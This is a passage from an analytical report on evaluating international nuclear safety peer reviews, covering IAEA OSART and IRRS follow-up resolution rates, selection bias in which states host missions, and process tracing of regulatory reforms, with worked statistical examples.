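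The effect of WANO's plant reviews is hard to test for a different reason. WANO reviews each unit about every four years, so no plants go unreviewed long enough to serve as a comparison group. It also gives extra support to members whose indicators are getting worse. Some would have recovered anyway, which would make the support look more effective than it was.

### A test using the timing of missions

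OSART missions offer a better opportunity because the IAEA reviewed different plants in different years. An analyst could take the plants that had their first mission in 2005 and measure how their performance changed between the three years before and the three years after. The analyst could then compare that change with the change over the same period at similar plants whose first mission came after 2008, repeat this for every year of first missions, and average the results.

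For example, unplanned losses might fall from 5.0 to 3.5 percent of output at the reviewed plants and from 4.8 to 3.8 percent at the plants still waiting for review. The estimated effect of a mission would then be a reduction of 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 percentage points. Plants that had already hosted a mission should not serve as comparisons, because they might still be improving as a result of it.

The "before" period also has to end before plants start preparing for a mission, or the analyst will miss improvements made ahead of the visit. Bad luck before a mission can also make the mission look more effective than it was. Suppose a plant that averages one scram a year has three, and its managers respond by inviting a team. The next year it will probably have about one again, even if the team's advice is useless. Analysts can look for this by checking whether the two groups followed parallel trends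 for several years before the missions.

The world has enough reactors to detect a large effect of reviews on scrams, but not a modest one. Suppose reactors average 0.7 scrams a year, and an analyst compares equal numbers of reactors that have been reviewed and reactors still waiting, using data from three years before the reviews and three years after. By the same statistical standards as for accident counts, detecting a 30 percent reduction would take about 100 reactors in each group. Detecting a 20 percent reduction would take about 250 in each group, more than the world's fleet could supply at any one time. Unplanned losses may give a more sensitive test, because they vary from month to month, while most reactors have few scrams or none in a given year.

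Shared learning would also make the missions look less effective than they are, because members of OSART teams take new ideas back to their own plants, some of which will be in the comparison group. Davis and Wolfram raised the same concern about utilities copying the methods of independent producers.

Neither Benson nor Davis and Wolfram included review missions in their models. Benson's data already contain monthly availability and unplanned losses for reactors in 38 countries up to 2017, so testing the missions' effect would mainly require adding the dates of each plant's missions. The IAEA is best placed to do this, since it organises the missions and runs the reactor database. It gave Benson temporary access to the restricted part of that database, on terms that prevented him from sharing the data.

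## Reading follow-up missions: how much advice is carried out

Until someone runs a test based on the timing of missions, follow-up visits are the most direct evidence of what hosts do with the advice.

### From finding to grade

An OSART finding begins as a reviewer's notes, which the team discusses with plant staff during the visit. The plant and the national regulator can comment on the draft report before the IAEA issues it. The plant then writes its own action plan. Three to five members of the team return for the follow-up, according to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?* They interview staff, read documents, walk through the plant and grade the response to each recommendation and suggestion.

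"Resolved" means that the plant has dealt with the finding. "Satisfactory progress" means that the work is on course but unfinished, and "insufficient progress" that the plant has done too little. After a follow-up at the French operator EDF, some suggestions graded "satisfactory progress" still needed more time and work, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA mission says EDF needs further safety improvements*. The time allowed also varies. At Borssele in the Netherlands, the IAEA split the follow-up into two stages and finished it 38 months after the first mission, instead of the usual 18.

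Regulators do more of the work themselves. They start an action plan during the self-assessment before an IRRS mission and update it afterwards, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Guidelines* (2013), since replaced by a later edition. Before the follow-up, the host evaluates its own progress and sends the team its evidence. The team can then leave a finding open, close it, or, while the host still has work to do, close it "on the basis of progress made and confidence in effective completion".

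Nobody from the host country may sit on the follow-up team. But the guidelines give preference to members of the original team, who have some reason to hope their advice worked. The reviewers also come from agencies that host missions themselves. For example, the acting head of Canada's regulator led the 2024 follow-up in Britain, and Canada has had its own follow-up. Such ties could encourage leniency, though his team left 14 of Britain's 43 findings open.

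### Results at plants

The rate of over 95 percent quoted earlier combines the top two grades. It comes from the IAEA's analysis of 35 OSART follow-ups between 2012 and 2018.

The IAEA's *OSART Mission Highlights 2016-2018* reports the two grades separately for the last 14 follow-ups in that period, which checked 228 findings. Plants had resolved 52 percent of the findings, made satisfactory progress on 46 percent, and made insufficient progress on 2 percent, or about five findings. So nearly half of the advice counted towards the high rate was still unfinished. Plants had resolved 47 percent of recommendations and 55 percent of suggestions. The IAEA considers such a gap reasonable because recommendations are generally more significant and can take longer.

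Later figures come from SALTO (Safety Aspects of Long Term Operation), a related IAEA service that reviews how plants manage ageing equipment when they plan to run beyond their original licence. Follow-up teams checked 132 findings between July 2018 and June 2022, according to the IAEA's *SALTO Missions Highlights 2018–2022*. Plants had resolved 32 percent, made satisfactory progress on 58 percent and made insufficient progress on 10 percent.

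In the SALTO results, the share of findings resolved fell from 48 percent in 2007–2015 to 32 percent in 2015–2018 and then stayed level. The combined rate went from 94 to 86 to 90 percent over the same periods, so on its own it would suggest a partial recovery that did not occur in resolved findings. The IAEA attributes many of the latest period's cases of insufficient progress to the COVID-19 pandemic, and others to political decisions about keeping plants open and to reorganisations at utilities. The pandemic cannot explain the earlier fall in resolved findings, but chance may account for part of it, since teams checked only 50 findings in 2015–2018.

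### Results for regulators

The IAEA's headline analysis covers only plants, so the results for regulators must come from individual follow-up missions. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, reported that the 2013 team closed 31 of the 32 findings from 2009. Another team closed 21 of 26 findings a year later, according to ONR's *IRRS mission page*. France had carried out 14 of 16 recommendations by 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA commends commitments of member states* (2017).

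More recent results are lower. Nuclear Engineering International reported on Canada, the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024) gives the British figures, and Dalton's *IAEA Praises Belgium's Commitment To Nuclear And Radiation Safety* (2026) gives the Belgian ones.

| Host | Year of findings | Recommendations closed | Suggestions closed | Total closed |
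|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2009 | Not separated | Not separated | 31 of 32 (97%) |
| United Kingdom | 2013 | Not separated | Not separated | 21 of 26 (81%) |
| France | 2014 | 14 of 16 (88%) | Not included | – |
| Canada | 2019 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 10 of 16 (63%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| United Kingdom | 2019 | 19 of 24 (79%) | 10 of 19 (53%) | 29 of 43 (67%) |
| Belgium | 2023 | 8 of 17 (47%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 22 of 32 (69%) |

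Spain had adequately addressed 12 recommendations and 20 suggestions from 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *Spain has successfully enhanced regulatory framework, says IAEA*. The article does not give the total number issued, so the share addressed cannot be calculated from it.

The first three rows add up to 66 of 74 findings, or 89 percent. This figure is rough because the British totals include both recommendations and suggestions, while the French total includes only recommendations. Britain also accounts for 58 of the 74 findings, and one of those was apparently counted twice, because the finding left open in 2013 was included in the next year's total.

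Counting recommendations and suggestions together can hide differences between countries, because a country may close most of one type and far fewer of the other. Belgium had closed almost all its suggestions but fewer than half of its recommendations. Britain in 2024 had closed a larger share of its recommendations, yet the two countries' combined totals are almost the same.

The last three rows add up to 63 of 95, or 66 percent. This does not show that regulators have become less diligent. According to the IAEA (2024), the 2024 follow-up in Britain involved 13 regulatory authorities, including bodies that oversee radiation in hospitals. Britain also had four years to deal with the 2009 findings but 13 months for those from 2013. The British report warns against comparing numbers of findings between countries.

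### Missions without a follow-up

All these rates leave out hosts that no team has revisited. If *f* is the share of findings that a follow-up team checked, *r* the success rate among those, and *u* the unknown rate among the rest, then:

overall rate = *f* × *r* + (1 − *f*) × *u*

By the end of 2018 the IAEA had carried out 204 OSART missions and 141 follow-ups. If each follow-up belonged to a different mission and all missions made similar numbers of findings, *f* was 141/204, or 0.69. If the 95 percent rate also held throughout the programme's history, the overall rate would be between 66 percent, if plants without follow-ups did nothing, and 97 percent, if they acted on every finding. The same calculation with the 52 percent rate for fully resolved findings gives a range of 36 to 67 percent.

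A missing follow-up does not always mean that a plant avoided one. Follow-ups became standard only in 1989, and 14 of the 16 missions from 2016 to 2018 had not yet had one, often because it was too early. The true rate is therefore unlikely to be near the lower limit.

The range could be wider for regulators. If follow-up teams had checked half of all findings and closed 89 percent of those, the overall rate could be from 45 to 95 percent.

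### Why a high rate can mislead

Hosts help shape the findings they are later graded on. The IAEA's *IRRS Workshop Highlights the Importance of Continuing to Enhance Regulatory Safety Oversight* describes self-assessment as a chance for a regulator to find its own opportunities for improvement. A regulator that lists a weakness, plans a remedy and then receives a recommendation to carry it out will probably do so. The preparation may have been valuable, but the resolution rate doesn't show how much the foreign team added.

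Hosts can also finish the easy items first. A regulator can rewrite a procedure by itself, but it may need a government decision to raise salaries. The five British findings still open in 2014 concerned longer-term programmes, including work on ONR's management system and a review of its licence conditions. In France, the 2017 team still wanted the regulator to secure enough staff and money. In Britain, the 2024 team found that recruitment problems had made two authorities less able to do their jobs.

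Some advice is mainly about documents. Britain's 2013 mission suggested that ONR publish its communications strategy, and that its management system state that one of its purposes is to promote a strong safety culture. ONR could satisfy the second suggestion by adding a sentence. But a regulator's changes on paper can have real effects, because operators have to follow its rules. By 2024, for example, Britain had begun requiring applicants to submit a safety assessment before they receive consent to work with high-risk radiation sources.

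Finally, the rate counts every finding equally. The OSART teams of 2016 to 2018 found poor equipment labelling and housekeeping at four of 15 plants. At two plants, the guidelines for severe accidents did not cover events such as simultaneous accidents at several reactors or an accident in a spent fuel pool. Each of these counts as one finding. Weaknesses in a plant's design may not appear at all, because OSART teams do not assess design.

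### A plant that resolves 95 percent

A hypothetical plant has a core damage risk of 50 in a million per year, and a mission there makes 20 findings. Fifteen concern things like labels, records and worker injuries, and have no measurable effect on that risk. Four concern faults like the open fire door described earlier, each of which accounts for 0.25 in a million. The last is that crews have never practised connecting mobile pumps and generators after a total loss of power. This accounts for 9 in a million, and fixing it would require new equipment and extra staff on every shift.

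Eighteen months later, the plant has resolved every finding except the last. As in the earlier example, it had planned 12 of the 19 improvements before the mission.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Findings resolved | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| Findings resolved, leaving out work already planned | 7 of 8 | 88% |
| Share of the possible risk reduction achieved | 1 of 10 in a million | 10% |
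| Fall in total core damage risk | 1 of 50 in a million | 2% |

If the four useful repairs were among the 12 already planned, the mission did not reduce the risk unless it made the plant act sooner. If the plant had dealt only with the pumps and generators, it would have resolved 5 percent of the findings and cut its risk by 18 percent.

### The argument about shallow commitments

Political scientists had a similar dispute about treaties in the 1990s. One group observed that states keep most of their agreements, usually without facing any penalty, and concluded that enforcement matters less than clear rules, discussion and practical help. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance was high but argued that this may be because most treaties ask for little more than states would have done anyway.

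They defined the "depth" of cooperation as the difference between what an agreement requires and what states would have done without it. The deeper an agreement is, the more each party usually has to gain by breaking it while the others keep it, so holding it together takes a stronger threat of punishment.

Suppose two countries can agree on a small tariff cut that makes each 2 units better off, or a deep cut that makes each 10 units better off. A country that cheats gains an extra 1 unit under the small agreement and an extra 8 under the deep one. If the only available punishment takes 3 units from a cheater, it will deter cheating under the small agreement but not under the deep one. Countries that understand this will sign only the small agreement. They will comply fully but get a fifth of the possible benefit.

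Nobody punishes a plant for ignoring an OSART recommendation. One argument is that hosts will therefore carry out the advice that is easy for them to follow, and reviewers who want to see results will learn to give that kind of advice. The IAEA's definition of a recommendation offers some support for this. It requires recommendations to be "realistic", which is sensible but favours requests that the host is likely to accept.

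The argument fits peer review imperfectly, however. A country that cuts its tariffs gives something up so that another country will cut its own, whereas a plant owner who follows good safety advice protects an expensive reactor whatever other plants do. Some hosts may not have noticed the problem, and for them advice without a penalty can be enough. The argument is stronger where the remedy is expensive, such as a long shutdown to rebuild a safety system, and much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

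Small improvements can also add up, but only slowly when missions are rare. The 204 OSART missions up to 2018 took place at 116 plants, an average of fewer than two each in about 35 years. If every mission removed 2 percent of a plant's remaining risk, two missions would remove about 4 percent and ten would remove about 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). For small improvements to produce a large gain, the advice would have to spread to plants that the team did not visit, or later missions would have to ask for more.

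Some evidence suggests that missions ask for more over time. After Fukushima the IAEA made accident management a standard part of OSART reviews, and the British mission that closed 31 findings in 2013 also made 25 new ones. Neither fact shows that the newer advice goes further beyond what hosts would have done anyway.

### What a better measure would record

A more useful record would start with a dated list, made before the mission, of improvements the host had already planned. Reviewers could then mark each finding as new, already planned or brought forward. They would also record the findings they dropped or softened after discussion with the host.

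Each finding would need an estimate of its importance. For equipment faults, this could come from the plant's risk model. For training or management, it might have to be a rough grade, which the team should assign before it knows how the host will respond. The UN's internal auditors (OIOS) already do something similar on their *Internal Audit Reports* page, which gives separate implementation rates for "critical" and "important" recommendations. Another UN document shows why this helps. In January 2019, all 17 recommendations that the UN Board of Auditors had labelled "main" were still in progress.

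The record should also separate a new document from a change that reviewers have seen in practice, never count unfinished work as closed, and show how old each finding is. *Statistics*, from Ireland's Railway Accident Investigation Unit, shows age by listing recommendations by year of issue. All 13 from 2009 are closed, compared with 13 of 35 from 2021 and none of 16 from 2022. A single average would hide the effect of age and make it harder to notice that five recommendations from 2016 are still open.

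The IAEA's database of OSART results is a good starting point for checking whether improvements last. It covers missions and follow-ups from 1991 onwards, except where the host has restricted the report, and the IAEA shares it on request with organisations and individuals in the nuclear industry. The agency could send reviewers back after five years to check a random sample of resolved findings. If 80 out of 100 fixes were still in place, a plant programme that resolved 52 percent of its findings would have lasting fixes for about 42 percent.

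## Correcting for which states invite and publish reviews

Even a perfect record of resolved findings would cover only the plants and regulators that had invited a review mission. Selection effects could bias any comparison with those that had not, so it matters who invites missions and why.

### Who hosts missions

GAO counted 155 OSART missions in 32 countries between 1983 and 2009. The table shows the number of missions per reactor for selected countries, based on how many reactors each had in early 2010.

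| Country | OSART missions to 2009 | Reactors in 2010 | Missions per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Armenia | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| United States | 6 | 104 | 0.06 |
| Japan | 5 | 54 | 0.09 |
| Russia | 6 | 32 | 0.19 |
| France | 21 | 58 | 0.36 |
| China | 10 | 11 | 0.91 |
| Ukraine | 14 | 15 | 0.93 |
| Czech Republic | 8 | 6 | 1.33 |
| World | 155 | 437 | 0.35 |

The United States, Japan and Russia had 43 percent of the world's reactors but hosted 11 percent of the missions. France and Ukraine, with 73 reactors between them, hosted 35 missions, and China and the Czech Republic, with 17 reactors between them, hosted 18. Armenia and India were the only countries with operating reactors that had hosted none.

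These rates are rough because a team reviews a plant, which may have several reactors, and because some missions went to countries, such as Italy, that had no working reactors by 2010. A country with a low rate may also inspect its own plants closely. According to the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, at least two resident inspectors work at every American plant, and in July 2025 the agency placed 92 of 94 reactors in the best of its five performance categories. Comparing Czech and American plants would therefore mean comparing frequent international missions with intensive domestic inspection.

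Missions have continued since 2009 at about five a year, compared with almost six a year before. The IAEA (2013) had counted 174 missions in 34 countries by June 2013, and its *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) gives a total of 227. The IAEA's *Peer Review and Advisory Services Calendar* shows that Russia hosted a mission at its Novovoronezh plant in January 2025 and that China hosted one that June at San'ao, which was not yet operating.

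GAO counted 44 IRRS missions to regulators in 26 countries from 1992 to 2009, including missions under a predecessor programme. Nuclear Engineering International has since reported on a mission to South Korea, which was not among the 26, and another to China, which was. As more countries host missions, fewer unreviewed regulators remain that could serve as a comparison group.

### Why they invite them

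States invite missions for different reasons, and each reason biases a comparison with states that don't invite them differently. The direction of the bias also depends on whether the analyst compares how safe the two groups are or how much they have improved.

| Reason for inviting a mission | Comparing how safe hosts and non-hosts are | Comparing how much they improved |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of doing well | Missions look too good, because hosts were safer already | Missions look too weak, because hosts have little left to fix |
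| Leverage at home, such as a regulator's case for more staff | Missions look too weak if hosts start with worse problems | Missions look too good, because reformers were already at work |
| Pressure from neighbours or lenders | Missions look too weak, because pressure falls on plants with a poor reputation | Missions look too good if the same pressure also brings money and new equipment |
| Need for help | Missions look too weak, because hosts start behind | Missions look too good if other aid arrives at the same time |

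Official announcements rarely show why a country invited a review, because they describe nearly every mission as requested by the government. But a senior Swedish official told GAO that countries face peer pressure to host missions. About a third of the 44 regulatory missions went to countries that had operated Soviet-designed reactors, which suggests that outside concern or a need for help often played a part. In France, the regulator, ASN, requests OSART missions in coordination with EDF, so the plant manager may have little say.

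If safer plants are more likely to invite review missions, hosts will have fewer safety events than other plants even when the missions have no effect. Suppose 100 strong plants average one event a year each and 100 weak plants average three. If 80 strong plants and 20 weak ones invite a mission, hosts average (80 × 1 + 20 × 3)/100 = 1.4 events a year, and the other plants average (20 × 1 + 80 × 3)/100 = 2.6. Hosts have 46 percent fewer events, and someone comparing the two groups could wrongly attribute that difference to the missions.

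Now suppose that missions cut events by a quarter, but regulators send teams mainly to weak plants. If 80 weak plants and 20 strong ones host a mission, hosts average (80 × 2.25 + 20 × 0.75)/100 = 1.95 events a year, while the others average (20 × 3 + 80 × 1)/100 = 1.4. Hosts have 39 percent more events than the others, even though the missions made every host safer.

### Matching and earlier trends

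Matching recovers the true effect in both examples. An analyst compares strong hosts with strong non-hosts, and weak hosts with weak non-hosts. In the first example, hosts and non-hosts have the same average in each pair. In the second, hosts have a quarter fewer events in each pair (0.75 against 1, and 2.25 against 3).

For real plants, the analyst would match those that hosted a mission with those that didn't, using reactor type, age, number of reactors on the site, and the record of scrams and safety events. These data must all predate the mission, because a good mission might change the later figures. Some hosts may have no match. If every plant of a certain design has hosted a mission, the analyst has no unreviewed plant of that design from which to estimate how the hosts would have performed without one.

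Matching also fails when no database records the difference that matters. Suppose 40 of the 100 weak plants get new managers who would reduce events from three a year to two even without a mission, and who also invite missions. Their plants have the same past performance as the other weak plants, so an analyst who matches on it will credit the missions with the one-third reduction that the managers achieved.

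Checking earlier trends can reveal some of these cases. If the number of events was already falling before the plant decided to invite a team, the new management is the more likely cause. But if the managers invited a team in their first month, the earlier trend would look normal.

### Whether treaties constrain or screen

Political scientists have argued over the same problem for treaties. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) examined Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. Beth Simmons had estimated in 2000 that acceptance made countries up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

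In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories had restrictions in 26 percent of yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 percent. But among countries that later signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70 to 31 percent over roughly the last four years before signature. The IMF usually encouraged members to remove their restrictions before accepting the obligation. This suggests the treaty may mainly have screened for countries that were going to comply anyway.

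To test this, von Stein used a selection model, which links two equations:

a state signs if: measured traits + u > 0

a state restricts payments if: measured traits + v > 0

Here *u* and *v* stand for all factors missing from the data, such as a government's commitment to open markets. A committed government is more likely to sign (high *u*) and less likely to restrict payments (low *v*). An ordinary regression doesn't account for this link, so its estimate of the treaty's effect includes effects of the commitment. The model estimates the correlation between *u* and *v*, with separate restriction equations for signatories and non-signatories. She found strong evidence of this correlation among signatories and concluded that the treaty itself had little power to constrain them.

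Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain those that sign. Because breaking a promise damages a government's reputation, mostly governments that expect to comply will sign. Concern for reputation then discourages them from imposing restrictions when a crisis makes it tempting. Simmons and Hopkins also argued that the treaty may have caused some of the improvement before signature, since governments prepare for obligations they intend to accept.

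On the statistics, Simmons and Hopkins objected that von Stein had changed several things at once. Her estimate of the effect was 13 percentage points, about 14 below the original. When they reran her model for a country one year after its last restriction, the effect was 16.4 points with the correlation between *u* and *v* fixed at zero. When they let the correlation vary, the effect fell to 12.9 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. By this calculation, selection explained only about 3.5 points of the 14-point difference. Most of the rest came from a different way of handling time. Simmons and Hopkins then matched signatories with similar non-signatories and found effects close to the original estimate. Among the matched signatories, restrictions before signing fell only from about 71 to 66 percent.

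The reply weakens von Stein's claim that selection explains most of the effect but does not eliminate her concern, because matching can account only for measured traits and she was worried about unmeasured ones. Her own method depends on assumptions about how those unmeasured traits vary, which nobody can check directly.

The disagreement over early compliance applies to nuclear missions. Suppose a regulator hires 20 inspectors in the year before an IRRS team arrives. The mission may have prompted the hiring, or a reforming government may have wanted both the mission and the inspectors. Budget papers that show when the regulator first asked for the posts could help distinguish between these explanations.

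Screening matters less for the Convention on Nuclear Safety, because almost every country with reactors has joined. Iran is the main exception. It hosted an IRRS mission in 2010, and the IAEA later sent an OSART follow-up team to its Bushehr plant, but Iran had still not joined the convention as of April 2026.

### When the law requires a review

A legal duty to host reviews can help correct for this selection because it gives the host less choice. The European Union's nuclear safety directive requires member states to complete an international peer review of their regulatory system every ten years, and NucNet describes IRRS as their "preferred choice" for meeting this duty. Announcements still describe these reviews as requested by the host government. For example, the European Nuclear Society's *IAEA Positively Concluded Two Missions To Croatia And Belgium* describes a 2023 visit to Belgium,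 part of the country's second IRRS cycle, as taking place at the government's request.

The most informative cases are countries that had never volunteered. GAO's figures show 14 EU members with operating reactors in 2010. All but three of them (Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden) had already hosted a regulatory mission by the end of 2009, so the duty could have added at most three new hosts, or 21 percent of the group.

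An analyst could compare all 14 regulators with similar ones outside the EU, without separating volunteers from the rest. Suppose an independent assessment found that the EU group improved by 1 point more than the others on a 100-point scale. If the three new hosts accounted for the whole difference, the average effect on them would be 1/(3/14), or about 4.7 points. This assumes the duty had no effect on the other 11, but it may have made them host missions more regularly.

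It also assumes that nothing else changed, which is harder to defend. The same directive introduced other safety obligations, which might explain the extra improvement. With only three new hosts, one unusual country could determine the result. Researchers would learn more by tracing what each of the three regulators changed than by relying on an average. The duty applies to regulators, so it provides no test of OSART missions to plants.

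States can still choose when to host a mission within the ten years, but the COVID-19 pandemic limited that choice for some of them. ASN reported that many IRRS missions took place in 2022 to make up for pandemic delays. An analyst could compare regulators whose missions went ahead just before the pandemic with those whose missions the pandemic postponed, provided that it disrupted both groups' ordinary work equally.

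### Taking part in the Convention

Parties to the Convention must report, but they differ in how fully they take part and how much they publish. GAO counted how many national reports and answers to other parties' questions states posted on the IAEA's public website.

| Review meeting | Parties due to report | Reports posted | Sets of answers posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 46 | 23 (50%) | 3 |
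| 2002 | 53 | 28 (53%) | 11 |
| 2005 | 55 | 30 (55%) | 6 |
| 2008 | 60 | 26 or 28 (43% or 47%) | 5 |

For 2008, the text of GAO's report gives 26 and its chart gives 28. Both figures are lower than in 2005. Eight countries, including Japan, South Korea and Belgium, had posted their previous report but did not post their 2008 report. Estonia, India and Pakistan posted theirs for the first time.

Countries that didn't post their documents weren't always trying to keep them secret. American officials said their answers were already on the NRC's website, and after GAO told them in March 2010 that the answers were missing from the IAEA's site, they fixed this in two days. Parties were also far more willing to share reports with one another than with the public, posting 61 on a members-only site for the 2008 meeting.

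According to the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, 13 of the 98 parties submitted no report for the April 2026 meeting, 11 submitted theirs late, and 33 asked no written questions. The other 65 asked an average of 84 each. Most of the less active parties have no nuclear power plants, with important exceptions. China's report was late, which left other parties less time to study it. Mexico, which has two reactors, asked no questions. Bangladesh, which was building its first plant, did not answer the questions it received.

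Lack of money explains some of the nonparticipation. In GAO's survey, half of the respondents said that limited resources had restricted their attendance at review meetings, and more than three-quarters said that limited resources had restricted their ability to send people to every country group. An analyst who treats nonparticipation as a sign of poor safety might therefore mistake a small travel budget for a safety problem.

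Only 12 of the 85 reports submitted for 2026 were public on the IAEA's website at the time of the meeting. This figure is not comparable with GAO's, because the IAEA now posts every report 90 days after the meeting unless the party objects. Some countries also publish on their own sites, as the United States did in May.

### Confidentiality and publicity

Publication is selective for missions too. Among 16 entries from earlier years in the IAEA's calendar, all seven IRRS missions (including Lithuania, Romania and Greece) and all four first OSART missions (including Beloyarsk in Russia and Penly in France) had reports available to download. None of the five OSART follow-ups, such as the one at Torness in Britain, had one. The sample is small, but the gap matters because outsiders need follow-up reports to check the IAEA's claims about resolved findings.

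If hosts hold back embarrassing results, the public record will look too good. Suppose ten hosts score 90 out of 100 at follow-up and ten score 50, for a true average of 70. If all the high scorers publish but only two of the low scorers do, the published average is (10 × 90 + 2 × 50)/12 ≈ 83.

The argument for confidentiality is that people admit more in private. About two-thirds of the parties in GAO's survey opposed letting the public observe review meetings, and some said that confidentiality had made their national reports more complete. But publicity may make it harder for a government to ignore a weakness, because its voters and neighbours would know about it. Most respondents wanted the public to have more access to the results of the meetings.

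Whether a public or a confidential review is better depends on how much publicity reduces candour and how much it increases corrective action. Suppose a regulator has ten weaknesses. If it admits eight in a confidential review and corrects half of them, it corrects four, the same number as if it admits five in a public review and corrects 80 percent. If it admitted only three in public, it would correct fewer than in the confidential review even if it corrected all three.

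No one has measured these rates for nuclear reviews, but the IRRS reports suggest that reviewers can still be candid when their conclusions are published. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority put its 2026 report online a week after receiving it, and VATESI, Lithuania's regulator, published its May 2026 mission report that July. Published reports contain uncomfortable findings, such as the recruitment problems at two British authorities. Interviews and drafts remain private, so outsiders cannot tell what reviewers softened or left out.

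The Convention has moved towards the same compromise. In 2009 French officials suggested letting the media attend the opening and closing sessions. In 2026 the organisers invited journalists to the opening session and to the part of the final session in which parties adopted the summary report, and webcast both. The country groups still met in private. Reports now become public unless a party objects, so researchers could test how publication affects candour. They could compare the reports each country wrote before and after this rule took effect, and count the specific weaknesses the country admitted before other parties asked about them.

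## Tracing changes in regulators and Soviet-designed reactors to international reviews

Where no good comparison group exists, researchers can follow one change at a time, a method that political scientists call process tracing. The investigator picks a change, such as a new law or a repaired reactor, and looks for records from the time that connect it with an international review. The investigator first checks the dates, because a review cannot have caused a decision that a government had already taken. But a change that follows a review may have had another cause. Better evidence is a record that would probably not exist without the review, such as a budget request that cites one of the mission's recommendations. An earlier plan with the same measures would count against the review's influence, as would minutes in which officials give another reason for acting.

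Drafters' papers can be much better evidence than officials' praise of whether a review caused a reform. Suppose an investigator initially thinks it equally likely that the review caused the reform or merely accompanied it. Officials credit the review in 90 percent of the cases where it was the cause but also, out of courtesy, in 70 percent of the cases where it wasn't. Hearing their praise raises the probability that the review was the cause from 50 percent to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 56 percent. Suppose the drafters' papers cite the review in 60 percent of the cases where it was the cause and 5 percent of the others. Finding a citation raises the probability from 50 percent to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.05), or 92 percent. Searching the papers and finding no citation lowers it from 50 percent to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.95), or 30 percent.

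### The 2009 survey

Most of the published evidence on the Convention is praise from officials. In late 2009, 32 of the 64 parties answered GAO's survey, including 19 with nuclear power plants and 13 without. The table shows their answers to five questions.

| Question | Very | Somewhat | Neutral or negative | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How useful was the Convention for safety in your own country? | 8 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
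| How useful was it for safety worldwide? | 18 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| How effective is peer review at getting national reports to describe and acknowledge problems? | 13 | 17 | 0 | 2 |
| How likely were most 2008 reports to describe and acknowledge problems? | 7 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| How likely were they to show learning from earlier reports? | 3 | 19 | 6 | 4 |

Parties rated the Convention as more useful worldwide than in their own countries. In GAO's survey, 56 percent called it very useful worldwide, but only 26 percent of those who answered the question about their own country called it very useful there. Respondents without reactors had less to gain at home, which may explain part of the gap. But even if all eight "very useful" answers about respondents' own countries came from countries with plants, they would make up at most 44 percent of that group. Officials know their own country's programme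 best, so their less favourable answers about it deserve more weight.

They were also more positive about the process than about the documents it produced. Thirteen told GAO that peer review was very effective at getting problems acknowledged, but only seven said that most of the 2008 reports were very likely to acknowledge them.

GAO promised not to identify anyone's answers, which gave respondents less reason to be diplomatic. But the promise could not remove the bias of people judging a treaty that their governments had joined and that many of them had worked on. A regulator could also call the Convention "useful" for the contacts it provided, without having changed anything at home. Twenty-two of 32 parties told GAO that the Convention had greatly improved communication among the international nuclear community, while only nine of 31 said it had greatly improved their opportunities to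 examine their own programme.

Half of the respondents saw the lack of performance metrics as a limitation, but a quarter said they measured their own progress towards the Convention's goals, some by checking their work against the results of IAEA missions. These parties could supply evidence that the survey did not collect, such as a weakness another country had pointed out and when they fixed it.

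GAO's interviews produced a few examples. After other parties questioned the American report for the 2008 meeting, the United States agreed to discuss stricter radiation protection standards with state governments and plant operators. This links a review to a specific response, though only a discussion. Russian regulators said contacts made at review meetings had led Russia and Finland to develop a system for better communication between their plant operators.

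### Regulators and laws

Chinese and Pakistani officials said the Convention had helped make their regulators more independent, but GAO did not name a law, date or document that would let a reader check this.

The Convention took effect in China in October 1996 and in Pakistan in December 1997, so any change it caused should have come after those dates, or shortly before them if the government was preparing to join. The most useful evidence would be changes in who appoints the regulator's head and who sets its budget, and whether the regulator has ordered an operator to do something expensive.

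The changes may have had other causes. By the end of 2009 China had hosted two international reviews of its regulator and Pakistan one, so these missions may have caused improvements that officials credited to the treaty. China also had 11 reactors in operation and 21 plants under construction in 2010, and would have needed a stronger regulator anyway. The officials' claims are plausible because the Convention requires parties to separate regulation from promotion, but the only evidence for them is praise, which in the example above raised the probability by only six percentage points. The requirement did not work everywhere. The summary of the 2008 review meeting, held more than 11 years after the treaty came into force, still recorded concern about the independence of some parties' regulators.

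A law or regulation that cites an IAEA standard is better evidence, since it shows that the drafters used the text. An analyst can estimate how much the standard added by comparing it with the old and new national rules. Suppose a new regulation has 40 requirements. Thirty were already in the old rules, six are new and match the standard, and four are new but come from elsewhere. The standard then accounts for at most six of the 40, or 15 percent. Even this may be too high, because national experts write the standards together, and a requirement in the standard can originate in the country's own practice.

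The EU's 2009 nuclear safety directive is the clearest example of this kind of influence. IAEA documents and the Convention helped shape its content, but its legal force came from the EU.

### What advice did at Kozloduy

Soviet-designed reactors offer the best natural comparison, because several countries ran the same designs and received similar advice but had different reasons to follow it. Western experts worried most about the RBMK and the VVER-440/230. The RBMK, the type that exploded at Chernobyl, uses graphite to sustain the nuclear reaction and water for cooling, while the VVER-440/230 is an early pressurised-water reactor. Neither has a containment structure, the thick dome that holds in radioactive material after a severe accident.

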